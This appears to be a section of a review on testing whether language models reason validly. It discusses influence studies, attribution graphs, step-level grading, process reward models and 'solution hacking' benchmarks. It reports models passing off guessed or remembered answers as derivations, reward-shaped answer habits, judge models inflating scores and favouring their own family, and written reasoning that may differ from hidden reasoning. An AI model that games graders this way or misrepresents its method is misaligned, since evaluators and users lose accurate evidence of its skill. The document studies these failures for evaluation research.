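Here L(x) measures how badly the model predicts the document, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. The gradients ∇L(x) and ∇f show how each changes when the model's parameters change slightly. H measures how sharply the training objective curves around the current parameters, which determines how far one document can move them. A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

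Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each reply, including any reasoning the model wrote out.

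For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even counting cases where separate documents each held one step. The influential documents often explained a method instead. For the 20 slope questions, documents showing how to calculate a slope ranked among the top 100 on 16 questions for the smaller model and on all 20 for the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, as we would expect if the model had learned a method and applied it to different numbers.

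The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so the documents that mattered most for a mathematical question could be missing. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant. They also searched part of the sample for the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found intermediate results in documents that had little influence. But they found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so the model had few complete answers to retrieve from the sample.

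The questions were also simple tasks that the models could already do reliably. The researchers acknowledge that a model may still retrieve the answer to a problem that appears many times in its training data. Their study shows that models can reason without looking up the answer, but a separate test would be needed to tell whether they do so on a contaminated benchmark item.

### From a few traced answers to a benchmark score

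These methods work best on short items. In separate studies, Nikankin, Kantamneni, Naganna and their colleagues all analyzed arithmetic problems that the model had solved and whose answer was a single token. Each attribution graph explains one output token, so analyzing an answer that comes after 5,000 tokens of output would take many graphs, and someone would have to decide which of those tokens mattered.

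Even on short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the attribution graphs they tried, and they published the successes. An experienced researcher usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for follow-up experiments. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 items would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and leave roughly 750 items unexplained. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate feature labeling, which takes up much of this work. This should make the analysis faster, but labeling alone can't recover steps that the graphs miss, such as how the network selects which earlier tokens to draw on.

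Large models aren't necessarily harder to study. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found that the difficulty depended more on the design of their attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, than on their size. In models with grouped-query attention, a design meant to make models more efficient to run, one or two components did most of the computation for a task. The computation was more spread out and harder to isolate in models with the older design.

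More than one explanation of a behavior can also be correct. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites several studies in which different sets of components could account for the same behavior. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret. If researchers switch off one route and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that route, or another may have taken over. The Dallas example had two routes to the same answer, so it is hard to classify as either "accepted strategy" or "unintended route".

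Studies of this kind can show that a particular computation occurs in a model and affects its answers to particular items. That computation may not be a legitimate way to solve the item. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model started from a target answer and worked backward to an intermediate result that would lead to it.

Studies of a network's internals can't yet establish how often a model uses a given strategy across a whole benchmark. Suppose researchers pick 80 correctly answered items at random, work out how the model answered 20 of them, and find an accepted strategy every time. With the other 60 unexplained, the model could have used an accepted strategy on anywhere from 25% to 100% of the 80. The researchers can't assume that the other 60 are similar, because the 20 they could explain may be the simplest.

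Understanding how a model solves a few items can suggest an easier way to test the rest. If a model estimates the size of a sum and finds its last digit separately, a bad estimate should produce an answer that is off by exactly 10. For 36 + 59, that could be 85 or 105. A student who forgets to carry would also get 85, but would have little reason to get 105. Testers could look for errors of exactly 10 in both directions across thousands of wrong answers, without examining the network's internals.

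## What does grading each step of a solution reveal?

Few testers can look inside a model, but anyone with a written solution can check whether it holds up. Suppose a test asks for 16/64 + 1/4, and a model writes this:

1. To add the fractions, simplify 16/64 first.
2. Cross out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

Outcome grading gives this solution full marks because its final answer matches the reference answer. Process grading also scores the steps, and step 2 fails because crossing out digits isn't a valid way to simplify a fraction. The same move would turn 26/64 into 2/4, but 26/64 equals 13/32. Step 3 is harder to grade because the addition is correct but relies on a result the model never properly derived. Many process graders therefore stop at the first error.

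*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent reasoning failure as a right answer with an invalid derivation. The reverse also happens, as when a model derives 1/2 correctly and then copies the wrong option letter. Unlike outcome grading, process grading can distinguish that slip from complete ignorance. But it judges only what the model wrote, which may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

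### Grading proofs with a rubric

A proof question has no final answer to look up, so somebody has to read the proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade eleven models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one, and two of them graded each problem independently. The organizers don't publish a marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one, with seven points per problem and partial credit for real progress.

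One problem asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n exceed a given number d. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a marking scheme in which a formula for each digit earns one point, so a model can earn that point without proving the claim.

The best score was 12.6 out of 42, by the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, and seven of the eleven models scored 2 or less. Leading models already matched top human competitors on the AIME, which grades only the final answer. Part of the contrast is due to the USAMO being harder, since the AIME is one of the competitions through which students qualify for it.

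The judges also found habits that answer grading doesn't penalize. Models often checked a pattern on a few small cases and then asserted that it always held, which is a decent way to guess a numerical answer but isn't a proof. On a problem whose answer was all even numbers, the model QwQ worked this out but then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training methods that base the reward on a boxed answer.

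Sheng and colleagues (2025) avoided the difference in difficulty by using IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequalities rewritten as questions with checkable answers. They used judge models to grade the same solutions, first on the answer alone and then on the steps as well. When the steps counted too, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and even OpenAI's o1 scored below 10%.

Models have since improved a great deal. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also cites a paper arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10.3 points on the USAMO, could win gold. By late 2026, AI systems had solved open research problems with proofs that a computer checked line by line. The early scores are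 therefore a poor guide to what current models can prove, but they are better evidence that grading answers and grading steps can give very different scores.

### Step labels from people

Experts can't read every solution that developers want to check, so developers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution automatically. Training one requires many labeled steps.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school word problems. A major mistake was a step that stated something false, or one that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labeled every step before the first major mistake correct, and the mistake and all later steps incorrect.

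Grading each step can reveal differences between models that grading only final answers misses. One of their models learned by imitating human-written solutions, and another learned from five worked examples plus rewards for right answers. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But among solutions with right answers, raters found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. This difference is only suggestive because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to find an error, and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

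The team's best system made reasoning errors in only 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. Its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Surprisingly, reward models trained this way matched people's step labels more closely than the answer labels they were trained on, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to these problems.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on harder problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative one. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as one that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. They saw the right answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them toward one path.

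### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation. A model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it N times. If c of the N continuations reach the right answer, then

soft label = c / N,

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

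These labels measure how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. Once the model has crossed out the sixes, it only has to add 1/4 and 1/4. All eight continuations would probably reach 1/2, so the invalid step would get the highest possible label under either rule. A continuation may also correct an earlier mistake, or make another that cancels it. A valid step can get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model that finishes it.

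*Math-Shepherd* checked the method against 160 hand-labeled steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because each extra attempt gives a bad step another chance to reach the right answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a software-testing study that also uses continuations, reports a similar error rate, with human inspectors correcting 46 of 450 step labels.

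*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares process reward models trained on different kinds of labels. In one test, the reward model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem, and the researchers checked only the chosen solution's answer. In the other, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers when picking from eight | Score for finding the first error |
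|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Continuation labels gave slightly better results for picking solutions but much worse results for finding errors. A reward model can give bad steps high scores and still perform almost as well when only the answer counts. Zhang and colleagues also found that four existing process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were largely grading the answer.

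### Combining step scores

To compare whole solutions, a tester has to turn the step scores into one number. Suppose a process reward model gives the three steps of the fraction solution 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95. If each score is the probability that the step is correct given the steps before it, the probability that all of them are correct is the product:

0.98 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09.

The minimum is 0.10, which also exposes the bad step. The average, 0.68, would hide it, which is why Shukla and colleagues argue against plain averages.

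The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently. Twenty steps at 0.97 each have a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.97. Three steps at 0.90 each have a product of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.90, so the product favors the short solution and the minimum favors the long one. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. When their model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, its pick had the right answer on 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

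Zhang and colleagues found that, for reward models trained on continuation labels, the last step's score alone worked better than either. Each score is already an estimate of whether the solution will end in the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times.

### How often do right answers contain wrong steps?

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built the error-finding test that Zhang and colleagues used. It contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 open-weight models. A grader has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

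F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A grader that approves everything has b = 100% but a = 0, and scores zero.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the reference labels. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five experts agreed.

Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 18.8% on the harder MATH. On two sets with olympiad-level problems, they found one in 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, so an Omni-MATH solution with a right answer had only about an even chance of being sound.

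These rates describe models from 2024 and earlier, many of them small. They also don't measure how often models solved problems in an unintended way, because the experts could count a missing justification as an error, and a model can use the targeted skill without writing out every justification.

Solutions with right answers but wrong steps are also the hardest for automatic graders. Zhang and colleagues tested several graders on 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in 1.2% of them, and the same model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. The best process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, found it in 64.5%. It was trained only on examples where continuation labels and a judge model agreed on where the error was.

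### A jury of models on AIME 2026

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied step grading to a newer model, Nemotron 3 Super, and to much longer reasoning. The model wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, and its reasoning traces averaged about 13,000 tokens. Four other models acted as a jury. Each listed the defects it found, with the step numbers and severity of each defect, and the system combined the lists into one verdict.

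| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 1,536 | 384 |
| Flagged defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| Traces with a defect rated above "neutral" | 505 (33%) | 372 (97%) |

Right-answer traces averaged about one defect each, but two-thirds had no defect above neutral and the remaining third averaged about three. Under the jury's instructions, reasoning is "fatal" only if it teaches a false general rule, whether or not the answer is wrong. Crossing out the sixes would count as fatal even though the answer is right.

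Wang and colleagues caution that nobody validated the jury's descriptions and severity ratings, so we can't assume the flagged defects are real. The link between defects and wrong answers is some evidence that the jury detects real defects, although wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems, where more steps may go wrong anyway. In a further experiment that supports the jury's judgments, Wang and colleagues had Nemotron retry the 877 flagged traces. It reached the right answer in 71.2% of cases when told only which steps were defective, and in 76.2% when also given the jury's descriptions and severity ratings.

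### Errors that graders and solvers share

Experts don't always agree with one another either. Ospanov and colleagues made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Two expert graders gave the same score out of seven in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of Cohen's kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. None of the 20 models tested matched expert grades this well. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make themselves, and 48 proofs of six problems is a small sample.

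Agreement also depends on what graders have to judge. Locating an error is simpler than grading out of seven, but in *ProcessBench* the first three experts agreed on the error's location in only 47.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared how different models labelled the steps of systems that search for information before answering. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to judge whether the step added anything new and useful.

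Random grading errors partly average out over many solutions, but errors that the grader shares with the solver don't. If a model skips a difficult step as if it were obvious, a grader with similar training may fail to flag the omission, in which case a perfect score would show only that the two models have the same gap.

Petrov and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave three model graders their marking scheme and a verified solution. Experts gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. It similarly inflated most other models' scores, so the inflation wasn't specific to its own solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the experts' scores, but it awarded 41.3% more points to solutions from OpenAI models. That could be because it misses the same errors those models make, or just because it scores a familiar style higher.

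Shukla and colleagues propose using graders from a different model family than the solver, and they don't count a different size or prompt as independent. This is sensible, but much of what a single grader misses is due to chance, and the same model could catch it on another attempt. *Reasoning Jury* tested this on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 competition solutions in which people had labeled every step. Its measure combines the share of wrong steps a grader catches with the share of sound steps it accepts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored at most 69.3 alone, but three samples of it debating one another scored 82.3, close to the 83.9 that GPT-5.4 scored alone. Debate between copies still can't recover an error that every copy misses.

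A jury of the four AIME jurors and one other model caught 75% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, and about a fifth of its flags were false alarms. Wrong steps are probably much rarer in the AIME traces, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the flags there.

### What a formal proof check establishes

Proof assistants such as Lean remove disagreement between graders. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. Lean would accept a valid proof that 16/64 equals 1/4, but would reject one that cancels the sixes. Petrov and colleagues considered formal checking too harsh for their purpose, since a minor error can cause the program to reject a mostly correct proof. Someone also has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

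A successful check shows that the proof is valid, but not how the model found it. The model may have recalled a published proof, or tried thousands of variants until the program accepted one. Either way, the proof could be identical to one a model found by spotting the key idea.

Grading the steps in ordinary language has the same limit. A student could find the sum from 1 to 100 by correctly adding the numbers one at a time. A process grader should give full marks because every step is valid, even though the teacher wanted to know whether the student could spot structure in a sum. Lightman and colleagues deliberately kept their labelers from favoring one path. That makes sense for judging validity, but it means their labels can't show whether a solution used the intended strategy. To check that, a tester needs a list of accepted strategies to compare the solution with, as the researchers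 in the SAT study had.

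## How often do correct answers to hard science questions bypass the skill being tested?

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions with the strategies that experts accept. It looks for "solution hacking", its term for reaching the right answer through a shortcut that bypasses the skill a question targets. For example, one question asks what shape a certain kind of elastic rope takes when it hangs under its own weight, to test whether solvers can derive the shape from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck on the tension in the rope, wrote that it remembered the answer (a parabola), and received full credit after adding a two-line justification.

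### Three tests for a hack

Let C(q) be the skill that question q targets, and M(q) the set of accepted strategies for it. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces C(q) with a strategy outside M(q). Ren and colleagues turn this definition into three tests:

- Targeted crux: does the shortcut replace a step that the question is supposed to test? Guessing some incidental value along the way doesn't count.
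- Capability bypass: does the strategy avoid the targeted skill, or is it just another way of using it?
- Derivational support: does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it show only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They sorted the hacks into five strategies and a category for the rest. The percentages are shares of the hacks that judge models flagged in each subject.

| Strategy | What the model does | Math | Physics | Chemistry |
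|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates until one fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Generalizes from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Asserts a remembered or plausible formula | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
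| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are rough estimates. When an early version of the judge and a human expert both flagged a solution, they put it in the same category only 47.8% of the time.

The same technique can be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another. Ren and colleagues compare two chemistry solutions that both test candidate compounds. In the hack, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% metal, and stopped without calculating the figure for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In the legitimate solution, the model used the data to derive an equation linking the masses of a salt's two parts before trying iron. It then checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

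Relying on a known formula can also be legitimate when the skill being tested includes finding the formula and adapting it correctly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The expected solution to one of them starts with finding a published paper on a similar problem in five dimensions and adapting its equations to four.

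### Six consecutive primes

The main mathematical example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is less convincing. The question gives a 32-digit number N and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to N. The model took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one product equaled N. Ren and colleagues conclude that this counts as a hack by all three tests, in part because the search shows only that the candidate matches the given product.

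But a match is enough to settle the answer. Every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order, so no other six primes can multiply to N. For example, to find two consecutive primes that multiply to 323, start from its square root, which is just under 18. The nearest primes on either side are 17 and 19, and since 17 × 19 = 323, there is no need to rule out other pairs. The thallium check did not guarantee a unique answer, because another thallium salt could also be about 81% metal.

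The primes solution therefore passes the test of derivational support, and whether it bypasses the intended skill depends on what the question was supposed to test. If that was finding the factors of N, taking the root and searching nearby is a good method, and probably what most mathematicians with a computer would do. If it was a particular argument from number theory, the search does bypass it, but the question was badly designed because it's so easy to solve another way. Ren and colleagues' rules allow candidate testing when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

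A flagged solution can therefore be either an unsupported guess or a sound solution that uses an unwanted method. The guesses are a much bigger concern for anyone deciding whether to trust a model's answers.

### How the researchers labeled solutions

Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer hard questions. Many came from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), or HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions that leading models of the time mostly got wrong. Others came from science olympiads and similar sources. A judge model screened the solutions for hacks, and the researchers picked 300, of which the judge had flagged 107 and passed 193. Twenty-one experts with PhDs labeled these 300 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

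The experts found hacks in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 26.5% of the physics solutions and 33.0% of the chemistry solutions, or 35.2% overall. These percentages don't estimate how common hacks are, because the researchers deliberately included many flagged solutions. Only one expert labeled each solution, so we also don't know how often two experts would agree on a judgment that depends so much on what a question is supposed to test.

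The researchers used 180 of the labeled solutions to refine the judges' instructions and kept 120 for a final test. The same three models form the resulting panel and decide by majority vote. No model judges its own solutions, so those count as hacks only if both of the other models vote "hack". The judges see the question and the solution but not the reference answer.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45. It missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts had labeled as hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean ones (17%). Judges tend to miss a hack when detecting it requires redoing the work. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The screening judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867. False alarms included complete case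 analyses that the judge misclassified as brute-force search.

Checking for invalid steps would not have solved the problem, because a grader that did this passed 14.7% of a set of hacks with right answers and found errors in 53.0% of clean solutions with right answers.

The experts and the judges saw only the written solutions, not the models' hidden reasoning. A model could guess an answer in its hidden reasoning and then write a tidy derivation. It could also work out a formula there but only state it in the solution, which would look like a hack.

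### How often the panel flagged solutions

The panel then judged solutions at three levels of difficulty. The easy questions came from the easiest parts of MATH-500 and from SciBench, a set of college science problems. The medium ones came from competition-style sets and the hard ones from HLE.

| Difficulty | Flagged, all models tested | Flagged, strongest current models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 2.2% |
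| Medium | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Hard | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because only strong models answered the easy questions, while the medium and hard results for all models include weak ones such as GPT-4.1, which took far more shortcuts. The shortcut rate in that column still rises steeply with difficulty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports the same pattern in its results on invented references.

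How often models bypass the skill depends on more than difficulty. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% of those to PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that PHYBench's answers, which are formulas, are harder to guess and check than a whole number or the name of a compound. HLE requires short, easily verified answers, which help with automatic grading but also make guesses easier to test. When a model answered a proposed question correctly with faulty reasoning, HLE's organizers encouraged the question's writer to change it, for instance by adding answer choices.

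All of these rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition of a hack requires a right one. They show how often models take shortcuts, not how much credit models gain from them. For that, Ren and colleagues calculated the share of credited answers that the panel flagged on the medium and hard questions. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. They then defined derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts only answers that are right and not flagged:

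adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − flagged share of credited answers).

GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the questions right, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged share of credited answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
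| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models but fell to third place after the adjustment. The figures at both ends of the range are shaky, though. GPT-4.1 solved so few questions that its 44.1% is based on just over 30 credited answers. Gemini is one of the three judges, so the panel flagged its solutions only when both other judges voted to, while any two of the three votes were enough to flag Kimi K3's.

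The researchers had one outside judge score every version in a model family so that the versions could be compared. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7. It then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8, so newer versions don't always take fewer shortcuts.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged (40 against 32). But that depends on how common hacks are. When they are rare, there are few to miss and many clean solutions to flag by mistake. Suppose the panel always catches 61% of hacks and always flags 17% of clean solutions. Out of 1,000 solutions, it would flag:

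| True hacks | Hacks caught | Clean solutions flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 214 | 110 | 324 |
| 300 | 183 | 119 | 302 |
| 100 | 61 | 153 | 214 |
| 0 | 0 | 170 | 170 |

With 350 hacks the panel undercounts slightly, and with 100 it reports more than twice the true number. Let f be the share of clean solutions it flags and m the share of hacks it misses. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is

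f / (f + m) = 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.388) ≈ 0.30,

so the panel would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same kind of threshold for judge models in general.

They also recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the true rate is π and the judge catches a share s of the hacks, then the flagged rate is p = sπ + f(1 − π). Solving for π gives

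π = (p − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.612 and f = 0.168, the 37.4% on hard questions becomes 46%, and the 28.3% on medium questions becomes 26%. The 2.2% on easy questions becomes −33%, which is impossible. If the panel had wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions to easy questions, it would have flagged far more than 2.2% of all solutions to them. Its false-alarm rate must be much lower on easy questions, so error rates measured on hard questions don't carry over to them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports negative estimates as zero, but doing that here would hide the evidence that the error rates differ.

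The panel's low rate on easy questions also doesn't prove that hacks are rare there. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge model that missed most of the defects in customer transactions, warns that a near-zero flagged rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. Assuming the panel raised no false alarms on easy questions, the true rate would be 3.6% if it caught 61% of the hacks and 11% if it caught only 20%. Hacks are probably uncommon on these questions, since a model that can easily derive an answer has little reason to guess, but no expert labeled any of the easy solutions.

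The 17% and 39% are also probably inaccurate for the full set of hard solutions. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, notes that how researchers draw a validation sample determines which error rates they can estimate from it. The screening judge had flagged 36% of the 300 labeled solutions, but only about 22% of all the hard solutions by the same three models, averaged across subjects. The sample therefore contains too many clean solutions that look suspicious and too few hacks that look clean. In the full set, the panel probably flags fewer than 17% of clean solutions and misses more than 39% of hacks. Both differences would move the threshold below 30%, which favors Ren and colleagues' claim.

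They made a correction that suits this kind of sample better. Experts confirmed 62.6% of the screening judge's flags and found hacks in 20.7% of the solutions it had passed. If it flags 22% of all solutions, the true rate should be about

0.626 × 0.22 + 0.207 × 0.78 ≈ 0.30.

Ren and colleagues did this separately for each model and subject. Their estimates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The final panel flagged about 24% of these three models' solutions on average, so it probably undercounts too.

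That is fairly good evidence for these three models on hard questions. But more than half of the corrected 30% comes from solutions that the screening judge had passed, each labeled by only one expert. If the experts had wrongly labeled one in ten of the passed solutions as hacks, the estimate would drop back to 22% and there would be no undercount.

The other eight models have no expert labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it is risky to assume a judge makes the same errors on every model. Fiedler measured how much more often a judge accepted right answers than wrong ones. On biology questions, the difference was 53 percentage points for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 18 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one model's error rates for both could make the worse model look better in that subject.

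The panel flagged less than 30% of credited answers for ten of the eleven models, which is the range where it might overcount hacks. If the panel's measured error rates applied to GPT-5.5's credited answers, about 9.5% of those answers would be hacks instead of 21.0%, and the model's adjusted accuracy would be 43.5% instead of 38.0%. The published data aren't enough to determine which estimates are closer to the truth.

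### Telling models not to guess

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. They wrote four instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let a model abstain if it couldn't solve a question rigorously. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered medium and hard questions, 1,008 solutions in all, under each instruction.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
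|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: solve step by step | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Guardrail: derive the answer, but search if that is the intended method | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Ban-list: use none of the listed shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Necessity: prove that the answer must be right | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Pre-commit: name the method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

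They argue that banning shortcuts would have raised adjusted accuracy if the models could have derived the answers they had guessed. Instead, under the strictest instruction, adjusted accuracy fell by 3.4 points, less than the 8.2-point fall in accuracy, and abstentions rose to 22.5%. They conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts.

This is reasonable, but 3.4 of the 8.2 lost points came from answers the panel would have accepted, so the strictest instruction also suppressed many apparently sound answers. Under that instruction, Gemini's adjusted accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 42.6%, while Claude's fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. The guardrail instruction gives cleaner evidence because it removed about two points of flagged credit without lowering adjusted accuracy.

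On medium mathematics questions, the necessity instruction raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could evidently derive some of the answers they had otherwise reached by shortcut. A solution that relies on a shortcut therefore doesn't demonstrate the skill being tested, but the model may still have it.

The researchers based the instructions and the judges on the same expert labels. Models that follow the instructions may therefore write solutions that these judges are less likely to flag, and some of the fall in flagged solutions could come from a change in presentation. Experts could measure how much by labeling solutions written under the new instructions.

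### Wrong answer keys and answers that are hard to guess

Adjusted accuracy can also understate a model's skill, because it gives no credit for a sound derivation when the answer key is wrong. Ren and colleagues' experts noticed defects in about 3% of the questions they sampled. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher rate among 98 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 had failed on every attempt. Physicists who checked them found that 86 had a wrong reference answer or a flawed problem statement, and only eight were real errors by the model. Removing the flawed questions and correcting the grading raised GPT-5.6's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

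Some of that increase comes from dropping questions the model had failed, but the physicists judged that most of those failures weren't the model's fault. Low accuracy on HLE physics, with or without an adjustment for hacks, is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the physics. A wrong answer key can also produce hacks, since a sound derivation won't normally lead to a wrong reference answer.

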